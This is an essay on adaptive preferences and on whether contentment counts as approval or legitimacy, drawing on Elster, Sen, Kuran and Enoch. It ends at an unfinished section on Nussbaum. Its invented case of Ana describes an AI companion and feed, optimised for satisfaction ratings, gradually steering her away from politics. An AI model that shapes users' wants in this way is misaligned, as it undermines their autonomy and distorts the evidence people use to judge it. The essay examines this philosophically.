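# Adaptive preferences and whether contentment shaped by AI counts as approval

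## Contentment, approval and endorsement

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds because certain options are, or seem, unavailable. Someone who cannot get into university may stop wanting to go, and may then truthfully say that life is fine without it. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster coined the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later made the phenomenon central to debates about poverty, the position of women and the measurement of well-being. Adaptive preferences also bear on political power. The high approval ratings a government can cite, or the happy users a company can cite, are weaker evidence that people accept its power over them if it helped to shape what satisfies them.

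In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin rejected the definition of freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. Under that definition, a person could become freer by wishing for less, and a tyrant or a "hidden persuader" in advertising could liberate subjects or customers by conditioning them to lose their original wishes. Berlin argued that such people may feel free, but the tyrant has produced the opposite of political freedom.

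Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, proposed the critical theory principle, which holds that acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the coercive power that the justification supposedly supports. Williams thought the principle sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what "produced by" covers. A broad reading would disqualify almost everybody's acceptance of almost any state, since states run schools and write the laws that people grow up under, while a reading limited to people whom officials have drilled or threatened would not cover those won over by a generous stipend or a pleasant app. Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, raises a different difficulty, that the principle is hard to reconcile with Williams's own wish to derive political norms from practices inherent in political life.

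The absence of protest does not settle whether people approve. The political theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), held that power is most effective when it prevents conflict from arising. AI complicates the question further because a system can now respond to people's wants and alter them in the same exchange. Keyun Ruan points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) that such a system can become highly effective at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

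### Terms

Everyday speech runs several of the relevant words together. The examples here all concern one commuter and a town's buses.

- A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person acts on it. The commuter would rather take the bus than drive, even on mornings when he drives.
- An aspiration is what a person hopes to have or become, including things now out of reach. He would love a tram line, which the town cannot afford.
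- Contentment is being satisfied with one's life or situation, as felt or as reported. He finds the journey to work perfectly pleasant.
- Approval is a favourable attitude towards an arrangement or a ruler, as expressed in a survey, a rating or behaviour. He gives the bus service four stars out of five.
- Endorsement is approval that rests on the person's own judgement and so can help to justify what he approves of. He has compared the fares and routes with those of other towns and thinks that his own town does it well.
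- Consent is permission, which makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. He signs a payment order, and the company may now take the fare from his account each month.
- Legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule. An elected council may fine him for travelling without a ticket. A gang that has seized the depot may not, however punctual its buses.

The passengers might sincerely believe that the gang has every right to fine them. A survey can measure this belief, which is called perceived legitimacy, but not whether the gang has that right.

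In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) argues that consent has moral force because it is valuable to be, to some extent, the author of one's own life. People who could not release others from duties would have little control over what happens to them. But people consent to one thing rather than another, which limits what their consent can justify. Enoch uses John Stuart Mill's example of a woman in a Mormon community who agrees to become a man's third wife. If her only alternative is to stay unmarried, she has agreed to marriage over no marriage, and her agreement does nothing to excuse the community for leaving her with only those two options. A user who accepts an app's terms because every rival imposes the same ones is in a similar but milder position.

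### Well-being and justification

Whether a person is well off is a separate question from whether that person's approval helps to justify an arrangement. Defenders of a popular ruler often answer the first and assume they have answered the second.

How well a person fares and whether their preferences justify how they were treated are separate questions. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a seriously ill patient who asks for an experimental operation that may cure or kill them. If the patient dies, the operation has gone as badly as it could, but the surgeon has wronged nobody, because the patient asked for it. Elster's fox, by contrast, decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. On a utilitarian count it loses no welfare by going without them, but its distaste can hardly justify keeping it from the grapes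 when the exclusion caused the distaste. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* argues that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so a government could not use satisfaction to choose between policies.

Enoch suggests that, on a simple view, wants resemble itches. An itch gives the same reason to scratch whatever caused it, and scratching brings the same relief. But the cause of a want matters to the force of consent, because that force depends on autonomy. Suppose a young woman gives up music for philosophy and lets a friend take her instruments. If she gave up music because she lacked the talent, the instruments are a gift. If someone lied to her about her talent, or unjustly kept her from musical opportunities, her permission may not carry its full weight, though she may be just as happy with philosophy in either case.

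The separation is incomplete because Enoch also thinks that an autonomous life is, other things equal, a better life. On his view, preferences implanted by injustice therefore reduce a person's well-being too. Someone who measures well-being purely by felt happiness would deny that, but both could agree that a high happiness score does not settle the question of justification.

A critic of contented subjects can make the opposite mistake of claiming to know what they really want. Berlin allowed that someone may know what is good for another person better than that person does, and may sometimes even be right to act on it. He objected to the further claim that the other person has thereby chosen it, through some "real" self she knows nothing about. Governments have used that claim to coerce people in the name of those people's own will. We can therefore deny that Ms Smith's approval justifies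 a regime without claiming that she disapproves of it deep down, and denying it doesn't license anyone to overrule her. Enoch says explicitly that a choice's lack of autonomy gives no reason to interfere with it. It weakens one of the usual reasons against interfering, but others, such as the cost and clumsiness of state intervention, may remain.

### What adaptation is not

People who praise a ruler they dislike are hiding their preferences rather than adapting them. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's preferences under perceived social pressure. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Kuran gave the examples of a gay person who stays in the closet and a Spanish Jew who, five centuries ago, pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. His 1995 book, as quoted in Econlib's *The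 Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as the one a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as the one the person ends up conveying. The two differ in falsification, whereas in adaptation the private preference itself has changed and the person can report it honestly.

Falsifying one's preferences is unpleasant, Kuran told Mounk, and people who do it will often stop once enough others have. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) uses this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 took everyone by surprise. Citizens who privately despised their governments hid it, which made those governments look invincible, even to themselves. A population that had adapted would have had no hidden hostility to release. A credible promise of anonymity should likewise change a falsifier's answers but not an adapted person's.

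Falsification can nevertheless lead to adaptation. Kuran has also argued that it distorts public discussion, which in turn distorts the private preferences people go on to form. If he is right, contentment that is now sincere may have begun in fear, even if a survey rules out fear today.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. It concerns how people feel rather than which options they prefer. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton's report that people with permanent colostomy bags feel better than they had expected to, and better than patients whose bags are temporary, but would still prefer to live without one. People can therefore report high life satisfaction while wanting something else as much as ever, so pollsters who want to know about that preference have to ask about it separately.

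Learning is harder to distinguish from adaptation. Someone who joins a choir, finds the rehearsals dull and leaves has learned something about choirs. A would-be composer who discovers that the career would mean losing most of her friendships has also learned something about that option. But the mere fact that an option is closed is no evidence of what it is like or what choosing it would involve.

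Pettigrew describes a case of learning under pressure. Holt has never wanted children, but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work of a parent. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew concludes that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because close attention to parenting itself formed the new preference. On this view, unjust pressure in a preference's past is not enough to discredit it. But the case is less clear than Pettigrew suggests, because a parent cannot hand the child back, and so has a strong motive to find the games worthwhile as well as an unusually good view of them. Holt might not be able to tell whether the motive or the close attention produced the new preference.

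Whether a preference is adaptive also depends on which options it compares. Enoch imagines a teenager who ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third, and who then realises that she will never be a composer. She chooses philosophy over law, as she always would have, so her preference has not adapted. It becomes adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing and would turn down a composer's career if she could have one. A citizen who prefers a competent unelected government to an incompetent unelected government is like the teenager choosing between philosophy and law. A citizen's preference is suspect if she once wanted elections and would now refuse them.

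### The case of Ana

In an invented case, Ana lives in a city with an elected council. She goes to its meetings and values her vote. Then an appointed administration replaces the council and runs the city's services with AI. Ana receives a stipend, an AI companion (a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support) and a personalised feed. The companion and the feed adjust to her satisfaction ratings. Nobody told them to reduce her interest in politics. Three years later, Ana no longer wants the meetings or the vote. She is not afraid of anyone. In a survey, she answers sincerely that life is good and that the council should stay closed.

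Ana says what she thinks, so she is not falsifying her preferences. She now ranks the closed council above the open one, and hedonic adaptation alone would have changed her mood but not that ranking. She is content and she approves, but she has not consented to the closure, which came three years before anyone recorded her opinion of it.

Whether Ana endorses the new arrangement is an open question. She may have learned from three years of services under the administration, which, if they ran well, are some evidence of what appointed officials can do. They are not evidence about council meetings, because there have been none. And if talk about the old council tended to lower her ratings, the companion and the feed would have brought it up less and less as they adjusted to those ratings, without anyone having planned it. Ana cannot easily tell how much of her change of mind came from the services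 and how much from the feed. Even if she is well off, that does not show which explanation is right.

In a variant of the case, Ana loses interest in politics while the council is still open and nobody has proposed closing it. She wants her evenings for music, so she stops going to meetings and practises instead. Everything else happens as before, and three years later she gives the survey the same two answers, so her answers alone cannot distinguish this case from the first. Because she gave up politics when she could have kept it, it is much easier to regard her lack of interest as her own. But she decided only how to spend her evenings. Many people who never attend council meetings would still object to abolishing the council, and Ana's opinion that it should stay closed, unlike her love of music, formed after the closure.

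## Sour grapes: Elster on wanting only what is available

Elster first set out his argument in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and reworked it a year later as a chapter of *Sour Grapes*. He argued against utilitarianism, which in the versions he discusses judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian planner takes those wants as given, but Elster objected that a policy can also produce the wants that the planner then uses to judge it.

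A planner who cited the fox's distaste for the grapes as a reason to keep them from it could defend almost any exclusion the same way, by imposing it first and then asking those excluded whether they want what they were denied.

Elster concluded that planners need to know how people came by their wants as well as what they want. As he put it, "ethics needs history". He did not conclude that planners should ignore wants shaped by what is available.

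### Two arrangements, each preferred by its own subjects

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. One town keeps its elected council (C). A similar town has an appointed administration (A), like the one in Ana's city. People in each town have adapted to their own arrangement, and they rate both arrangements out of ten.

| | Rating of C | Rating of A |
|---|---|---|
| People living under C | 7 | 4 |
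| People living under A | 4 | 7 |

Each government can truthfully report that its own people prefer its arrangement by three points. These reports do not help a third town choose between the two arrangements. Pooling the answers does not help either. If the towns are the same size, both arrangements average 5.5. If twice as many people live under A, then A averages 6 and C averages 5, so a ruler could raise the score of either arrangement by imposing it on more people.

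Elster distinguishes ordinal utilitarians, who use only people's rankings, from cardinal utilitarians, who add up amounts of satisfaction. Ordinal utilitarians have no way to choose between C and A. Cardinal utilitarians compare the 7 that people under C give to C with the 7 that people under A give to A. These tie, but C would win if the first figure were 8. Elster accepts that cardinal utilitarians can usually reach a decision, but he thinks it is sometimes the wrong one.

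The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker argues in *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* that adaptation leaves more order than the table suggests. He considers sequences of changes in which people prefer each new situation to the last, judging by the preferences they have at the time. He proves that, under some technical conditions, no such sequence can return to its starting point if preferences are adaptive. One situation can then rank above another if a sequence of improvements leads from the lower to the higher. Nobody in the two towns would welcome a direct switch, but if a series of small, welcome steps led from C to A, no such series would lead back, and A would rank higher. This gives the third town a ranking, but it doesn't meet Elster's objection, because people would judge each step by preferences that the previous step had helped to form.

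### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main example is the question of whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain. He compares pre-industrial society (x), the industrial society Britain got (y), and a possible industrial society whose benefits are larger or reach more people (z). He stipulates only how people rank these societies and how total satisfaction compares across them, so the figures here are invented to fit.

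| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial preferences | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Industrial preferences | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the society they like best. Afterwards they would hate to go back, but they have also learned to want z, which they cannot have, and their satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 5. Ordinal utilitarians cannot say whether the change was good, because people prefer the society they live in both before and after it. Cardinal utilitarians have to say that Britain should have stayed as it was.

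Elster finds that unacceptable. In his story people become frustrated because they no longer limit their wants to what they can get, and he counts this as a gain in autonomy. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. Anyone who thought it did would have to approve of solving social problems with tranquillisers. He does not think the pursuit of goods is always liberating, and says it becomes an addiction at some point, but not in the early stages of industrialisation.

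The example depends on where the frustration came from. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US armed forces published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of it were good. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotion. Elster suggests that frequent promotion may instead have released soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they began to want a rank they had not cared about before. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration from false hopes as irrational, but not frustration from new wants. Elster admits that hopes and wants reinforce each other, that he has no simple way to separate them, and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

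Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1983, doubted that the comparison makes sense. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850. Someone in 1850 might say that a given man's life in 1750 looks tough, but would probably have been all right for anyone who had grown up in it. Barry thought it made more sense to ask which of the two was happier, but an ordinal utilitarian cannot use the answer. He also questioned the claim that cardinal utilitarians must prefer the past. If they count satisfied wants, rather than the absence of unsatisfied ones, a person with many frustrated wants can still count as better off if he also has more satisfied ones. These objections are weaker against the two towns, whose people are alive at the same time and could visit each other.

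The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (1991) points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that Elster offers two signs of autonomy that conflict in this case. The first is wanting something beyond what is available, as the industrial population wants z. The second, which Elster proposes only tentatively, is that a change in the available options should not reverse anyone's strict preference between two things. A fox that gives up on grapes, for example, should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. The industrial population shows the first sign but not the second, because it has reversed its preference between x and y. Elster could reply that a reversal shows only that at least one of the two rankings is not autonomous, and that here it is the earlier one. But he would need the history of both rankings to establish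 that, because the reversal alone does not show which ranking is not autonomous.

### Learning, addiction and reversibility

Sen argued that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to the city need not be permanent, since people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience. It might therefore be right to move labourers who would be glad of it afterwards. Elster replies that this depends on why they would be glad. They may have learned what city life is like, or they may have resigned themselves to it.

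Elster's test is to imagine sending them back to the countryside. If they learned something in the city, they will still know it after they return, and their preference for the city should survive. If they merely got used to the city, they will get used to the countryside again. In that case their preference reflects where they are living and gives no reason to move them either way. Elster would give extra weight to people who have tried both lives, and he considers a policy that lets people experiment without commitment. But he adds that if the authorities moved people to the countryside every second year, those people would end up better informed and with less character.

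Elster does not treat irreversibility as proof of learning, because some addictions are irreversible too. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who once worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside, and who might be either addicted or well informed. A reversal does not prove that there was no learning either, since the labourer may learn something new about farming on going back. Reopening the council would be a similar experiment for Ana. If she soon wanted her vote again, that would suggest she had adapted to its absence. If she still did not want it, she might have learned something from the administration, or her companion and feed might have left her with a lasting habit.

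### Wants that come first, and wants for what is forbidden

Sometimes people want only what they can get because they have restricted their options to fit what they already wanted, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their wish to stay together came before the restriction and explains it, whereas in adaptation the restriction comes first. Adaptation can also follow precommitment, since a couple who married to protect their love may later stay in love partly because leaving is difficult. Elster notes that some people refuse to marry for this reason. He applies the same distinction to political submission. Subjects who glorify their ruler may do so because they have already had to submit, so their praise does not show that they ever wanted a master.

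Elster also describes the opposite of sour grapes, which he calls counteradaptive preferences, where people want something because they cannot have it. His example is a person who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London. Mongin objects that this person can travel at any time, so the preference depends on where they are, not on which options are open to them. The proverb about greener grass beyond the fence is a better example.

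Elster takes an example from von Weizsäcker that shows how counteradaptive preferences can harm a person. Someone has ½ a unit of one good, say bread, and 1½ units of another, say wine, and always wants more of whichever they have less of. They first accept ¾ of bread and ½ of wine, then ¼ and ¾, then ⅜ and ¼. Each exchange brings more of the good they had less of, yet their total falls from 2 units to ⅝. Losing such a craving makes a person freer and better off, whereas losing an adaptive preference may leave them freer but more frustrated, which is why Elster thinks adaptive preferences are the harder problem for ethics.

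Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which changes what people value, from wishful thinking, which changes how they see the facts. An employee who misses a promotion may decide that the managers fear talented people, which is wishful thinking, or that the senior job is not worth having, which is an adapted preference. Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes* that the fox is a poor example of adaptation. The fox is mistaken about how the grapes taste, but it could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake.

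### Can rulers produce resignation on purpose?

Lukes argued in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have, by controlling information, the mass media and upbringing. In his 1982 essay, Elster asks whether Lukes means that rulers instil these desires deliberately, or only that the desires benefit rulers and exist for that reason. Elster rejects both claims.

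Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in rejecting the first claim. He says rulers' behaviour can lead their subjects to hold convenient beliefs and values, but only if the rulers are not trying to achieve this. He regards the subjects' states of mind as "essentially byproducts", which arise when people are aiming at something else. Commanding someone to be spontaneous fails for a similar reason. Elster rejects the second claim because a benefit to the rulers does not explain why anyone else resigns themselves. Frustration would be dangerous for the rulers, but it is also psychologically intolerable for the ruled, and Elster thinks the relief to the ruled explains their resignation.

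Elster claims that people adapt their own wants without noticing, and that rulers cannot produce this adaptation by aiming at it. He allows that people can manipulate each other's wants in other ways, and the same essay condemns deliberate manipulation outright because it violates autonomy. But he gives little evidence that rulers cannot induce adaptation on purpose. In a review, Barry argues that Elster is too quick to declare such things impossible, since people often change their own feelings on purpose by seeking out or avoiding upsetting experiences. If people can do that to themselves knowingly, it is hard to see why a ruler could never do it to subjects who are unaware of it.

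Even if Elster is right, rulers may not need to teach people to be resigned, because they can deliberately close an option and leave people to adjust to the loss. Ana's administration closed the council on purpose, but nobody had to intend for her to lose interest in it. So the administration could still be responsible for her contentment even if nobody planned it.

### Sour grapes and character planning

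Elster objects to only some adjustments of wants to limits. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want less, which he calls character planning. The planner notices the frustration, understands its cause and sets out to change. The fox does none of this, and what Elster calls a drive changes its wants "behind its back", as he puts it. Character planning can therefore make people happier without reducing their autonomy, though in the preface to the 1983 book he concedes that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about how far people can choose their characters.

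The results often differ too. Sour grapes usually involves running down what is out of reach, and tends to go further than necessary. Planners usually try to think better of what they have. A man whose first choices all refused to marry him can dwell on their faults or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted. Mongin notes that this contrast is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Lowering one option by three points changes the gap between the two options exactly as much as raising the other by three. Elster says that in general one can tell sour grapes from planning only by looking at how the wants were formed.

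The philosopher Ben Colburn finds three accounts in Elster's book of what one should look for, and argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that none of them works.

A decision to change one's character has causes, just as sour grapes does, and Elster does not argue otherwise. Causation therefore cannot be what distinguishes the two, which is a problem for the answer that sour grapes is a purely causal process whereas character planning is deliberate.

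Another answer, that sour grapes is unconscious and character planning is conscious, would make far too many preferences count as failures of autonomy. People do not usually decide to become hungry, and nobody thinks that wanting dinner is a failure of autonomy. Most preferences probably form without conscious planning.

The last answer is that drives shape the fox's wants, while higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, shape the planner's. Colburn takes this answer most seriously, because some influential theories define autonomy in terms of higher-order preferences. He argues against it with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes but wants to have only obedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order preference has shaped a lower one, so by this answer she is planning her character. But she may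 want to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women, in which case her higher-order preference is itself sour grapes. The answer also fails for someone who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food in order to eat more. This looks like character planning, even though an ordinary appetite is directing the change.

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) looks at the preferences people end up with, and argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences while sour grapes does not. An applicant who fails to get a well-paid job in Paris might say that it was not worth having, yet still want high pay and still want to live in Paris. The applicant has changed their verdict on one job without changing any of the reasons behind it. A planner would reconsider how much pay and Paris matter, and would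 rank other jobs differently as a result.

Bovens's test is practical because an interviewer could apply it without knowing anyone's past. The philosopher David Zimmerman objected that the content of preferences is the wrong place to look and that Bovens misses important kinds of adaptation, and Colburn agrees. A slow and thorough adaptation could pass the test. If Ana had lost interest only in council meetings, her other opinions might reveal the adaptation. But if over three years she has also come to find elections, petitions and residents' associations tedious, her preferences fit together perfectly, and the closure may still explain all of them.

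### Autonomy as whatever is left over

Elster needs a dividing line because he has no positive definition of autonomy. He says in the book that autonomy will have to be "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the desires produced by a short list of bad mechanisms. Colburn objects that this is circular. Sour grapes is on the list because it undermines autonomy, but autonomy only means not coming from anything on the list. We therefore could not decide whether to add advertising to the list, or remove sour grapes from it, by asking whether the mechanism undermines autonomy. To fix this, Colburn asks whether the cause of a preference could still be its cause if the person knew about it.

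Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose the taste for what they cannot, and Barry sees no reason to call this irrational when it might be merely non-rational and fortunate. British people in 1850 liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than their ancestors had in 1750, and this does not look like a failure of reason. Barry suspects that the fox's fault is self-delusion, which many cases of adaptation do not involve. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven's two-part critique, also denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality.

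These criticisms weaken Elster's general claim that adaptation undermines autonomy more than they weaken his argument about the fox and the planner. Even if nothing is wrong with the fox's change of mind, the planner cannot use it to justify the exclusion that caused it.

### Do people really devalue what they cannot get?

Studies from the 1960s to the 1980s found that people tend to rate likely events as desirable, with average correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between how probable they thought something was and how much they liked it. But wishful thinking could also produce this correlation, because people may expect what they already want. To tell whether expectation shapes liking or liking shapes expectation, a researcher has to change how probable something seems and see whether people's liking for it changes to match.

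Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied this with 288 Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans just before the 2000 US presidential election. They varied how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed to win and asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans rated both candidates as more desirable when their chances seemed better and less desirable when they seemed worse. "Sour grapes" refers to the lower ratings of their own candidate when he seemed likely to lose, and "sweet lemons" to the higher ratings of his opponent when the opponent seemed likely to win.

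In a second study, 203 students rated a possible increase or decrease in their tuition fees, which was either large or small and had a low, medium or high likelihood. Across the two studies, people adjusted their ratings to the likelihood only when they had a real stake in the outcome, and they did so for both welcome and unwelcome outcomes. The need for a stake helps to rule out the explanation that people follow the crowd or treat popularity as a sign of quality. As Kay and colleagues point out, a bandwagon effect should sway uncommitted voters most easily.

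Tom Pyszczynski found a similar pattern in an earlier lottery experiment, which Kay and colleagues discuss. People who thought they had a relatively good chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who thought their chance was poor, but only when the prize was large.

In these experiments the outcome was still uncertain. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied what happens when a change takes effect, using San Franciscans facing a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario facing a smoking ban, and Americans awaiting Donald Trump's presidency. In all three cases, people rationalised the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. They had little time to learn anything new about the ban or the president, so learning is unlikely to explain the shift.

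The results support Elster's view that people adapt without anyone telling them to, and they suggest that adaptation can begin quickly. They are less informative about how deep the change goes. Someone who rates a losing candidate a little lower may still vote for that candidate, whereas Elster's fox no longer wants the grapes at all. There is also evidence that people sometimes want a thing more when it is harder to get, and Kay and colleagues note that theories of scarcity and reactance predict this. We therefore cannot predict from Elster's theory alone whether a person who loses an option will stop wanting it or want it more.

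## Sen and Nussbaum on deprived people who want little

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before it gave up on them, but many of the people Sen and Nussbaum write about never wanted what they lack. Suppose Ana has a daughter, Lena, born after the council closed. Lena grows up under the appointed administration, never attends a meeting and sees no point in having a vote. She has no frustration to escape, and she hasn't talked herself out of wanting anything. If her contentment is poor evidence that all is well, the reason cannot be that she changed her mind.

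Sen and Nussbaum object to measuring well-being by satisfaction because it overlooks people's circumstances. Someone can be hungry, overworked or without rights and still be satisfied. That person need not be irrational. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, says that taking pleasure in small mercies makes good sense for people who see no prospect of anything better, because it saves them from disappointment.

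### Sen's case against happiness and desire

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever people choose. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) asks whether utility in any of these senses could be what makes a life go well, or could at least measure the value of other things, such as food and housing.

These two roles can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a person would prefer this year's goods to last year's in either year, but has become harder to please. Sen only ranks the four satisfaction levels, so the figures here are invented.

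| | Last year's goods | This year's goods |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by last year's tastes | 7 | 9 |
| Satisfaction by this year's tastes | 4 | 6 |

An economist who values the goods by the person's preferences will say that the standard of living has risen, because this year's goods score higher in both rows, while one who counts satisfaction itself will say that it has fallen from 7 to 6. The two measures disagree in Sen's example even though the person's ranking of the goods never changes, whereas Elster's industrial population had reversed its ranking of two societies.

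Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only valuable thing in a life. He imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen cannot believe that this man has a high standard of living. Happiness is also a poor measure of other valuable things, because a person can say without contradiction that he still values something but has learned to be happy without it.

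Desire is closer to valuing, but Sen thinks we usually desire things because we value them. "I want it because I value it" makes sense as an answer, while "I value it because I want it" is baffling. Desire also takes confidence, and people whom society has treated badly may lack the courage to want what others want as a matter of course. They may not desire something only because they have no hope of getting it, and they might value it highly on what Sen calls "serious and fearless reflection".

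This differs from the fox's condition, since the fox has come to think badly of the grapes. A farm worker who never thinks about owning land may still think that owning land is a fine thing. If an adaptive preference is defined as a ranking, he may not have one, because he would take the land if someone offered it. Sen's argument also applies to him. Sen denies that fulfilling all of the worker's few desires makes him as well off as someone whose large desires are equally fulfilled. Sen objects to comparing people by the strength of their desires because the comparison is distorted in favour of the confident, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

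Choice is no better as a measure of well-being. People choose things for the sake of their country, their football team or a great-aunt, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell how much the chooser benefits.

Instead of satisfaction, Sen looks at what people manage to do and be, which he calls functionings, and at their real opportunities to achieve these, which he calls capabilities. He doesn't use income or possessions either, because a richer person can have a lower standard of living. He describes two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Being well nourished is a functioning. So is appearing in public without shame, an example he takes from Adam Smith, who noticed that the clothes this requires vary from one society to another.

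### How acceptance sustains inequality

Sen refuses to treat people's perceptions as a measure of their well-being, but he thinks those perceptions strongly affect it. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* he writes that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived". A lack of protest therefore doesn't show that people are equal, and it can be part of what keeps an inequality in place.

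Sen explains the process with a model of bargaining inside a household. Husband and wife both gain from living together but have opposed interests in dividing the gains. In the standard model, devised by the mathematician John Nash, the division depends on how well each would manage if cooperation failed. Suppose they have ten units to share, and each would have two if they separated. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over separation, which gives them five each. If the wife would instead have nothing after separation, while the husband would still have two, the same rule gives him six and her four.

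Sen argues that the model leaves out what the two people believe. A woman who thinks only of her family's total will see every division of the ten units as equally good, so she will have no reason to object to receiving two. The outcome will also tend to favour whoever seems to contribute more, and families often judge contributions by the money each person brings in, regardless of unpaid work. A worse share then means less education and fewer chances of outside work, which weakens the woman's position in the next round of bargaining. Her acceptance is therefore partly a cause of her deprivation as well as an effect.

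Sen adds that people have aims besides their own well-being. A mother who gives her food to her children may be achieving what she set out to do. He calls this her agency and thinks it matters in its own right, but she is still undernourished. Some anthropologists had argued that the idea of personal welfare does not apply to rural Indian women who answer for the family when asked about their own welfare. Sen replies that hunger and illness harm a woman whether or not she thinks of herself as separate from her family, and that outside work or political organising can quickly change how she sees herself.

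### Reports of illness

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, describe it as India's first public health survey. Sen reported in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that nearly half the widowers called themselves ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen thought it very unlikely that they were so much healthier than the widowers. In his work on the famine, he also found that the ratio of male to female deaths was much the same as in normal years, which gives no sign that women escaped its effects.

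The widows may not have noticed their ailments, or may have thought them too ordinary to mention. Some may have been afraid to seem a burden to the relatives they depended on, which would be closer to preference falsification. We can't tell from the percentages which of these explanations applies. Whichever does, an official who used the answers to plan clinics would have sent the doctors to the widowers.

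Sen later compared Indian states in his editorial *Health* (2002) for the British Medical Journal. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy in India, at about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had poor schools, poor medical care and short lives, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States reported even higher rates of each disease than people in Kerala. Anyone who relied on self-reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three. Sen's explanation is that educated people with access to doctors learn to recognise treatable conditions, while people without them regard the same symptoms as a normal part of life. He makes an exception for pain, because a person who doesn't feel pain isn't in pain.

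Kerala has kept its lead. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level*, a study of Indian survey data, gives these numbers of reported cases per 1,000 people:

| | 1995 | 2004 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 56 | 95 | 106 | 79 |
| Kerala | 112 | 266 | 370 | 294 |

Some of the difference in reported illness is probably real. Kerala's people live longer, and old people are ill more often. Sen notes that Kerala still has the highest rate among people of the same age. But good doctors also keep chronically ill people alive who would have died in Bihar.

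Comparisons between individuals have gone against Sen. If disadvantaged people fail to perceive illness, those with the least education should report the least of it. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found the opposite in three national surveys. The odds of reporting an illness were about 1.5 times as high for Indians with no education as for those with the most. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in a 2014 survey, that people of lower social and economic status tended to report more illness, but they cite a study within Kerala by T. R. Dilip in which the best-off households reported more than the poorest.

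These findings refute the idea that deprived people underreport illness so much that the poor look healthier than the rich, but the poor may still leave some illness unreported. Suppose that 60 out of 100 uneducated people are ill and half of them say so, while 25 out of 100 educated people are ill and 20 of them say so. A survey would record 30 cases among the uneducated and 20 among the educated. It would correctly show that the uneducated are in worse health, but it would show a gap of 10 cases instead of 35.

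Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health with test results for the same people, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. This supports Sen's warning about health statistics. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms. Someone who has never had their blood pressure taken may not know they have the condition, and may want good health as much as anyone.

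### The women in Nussbaum's book

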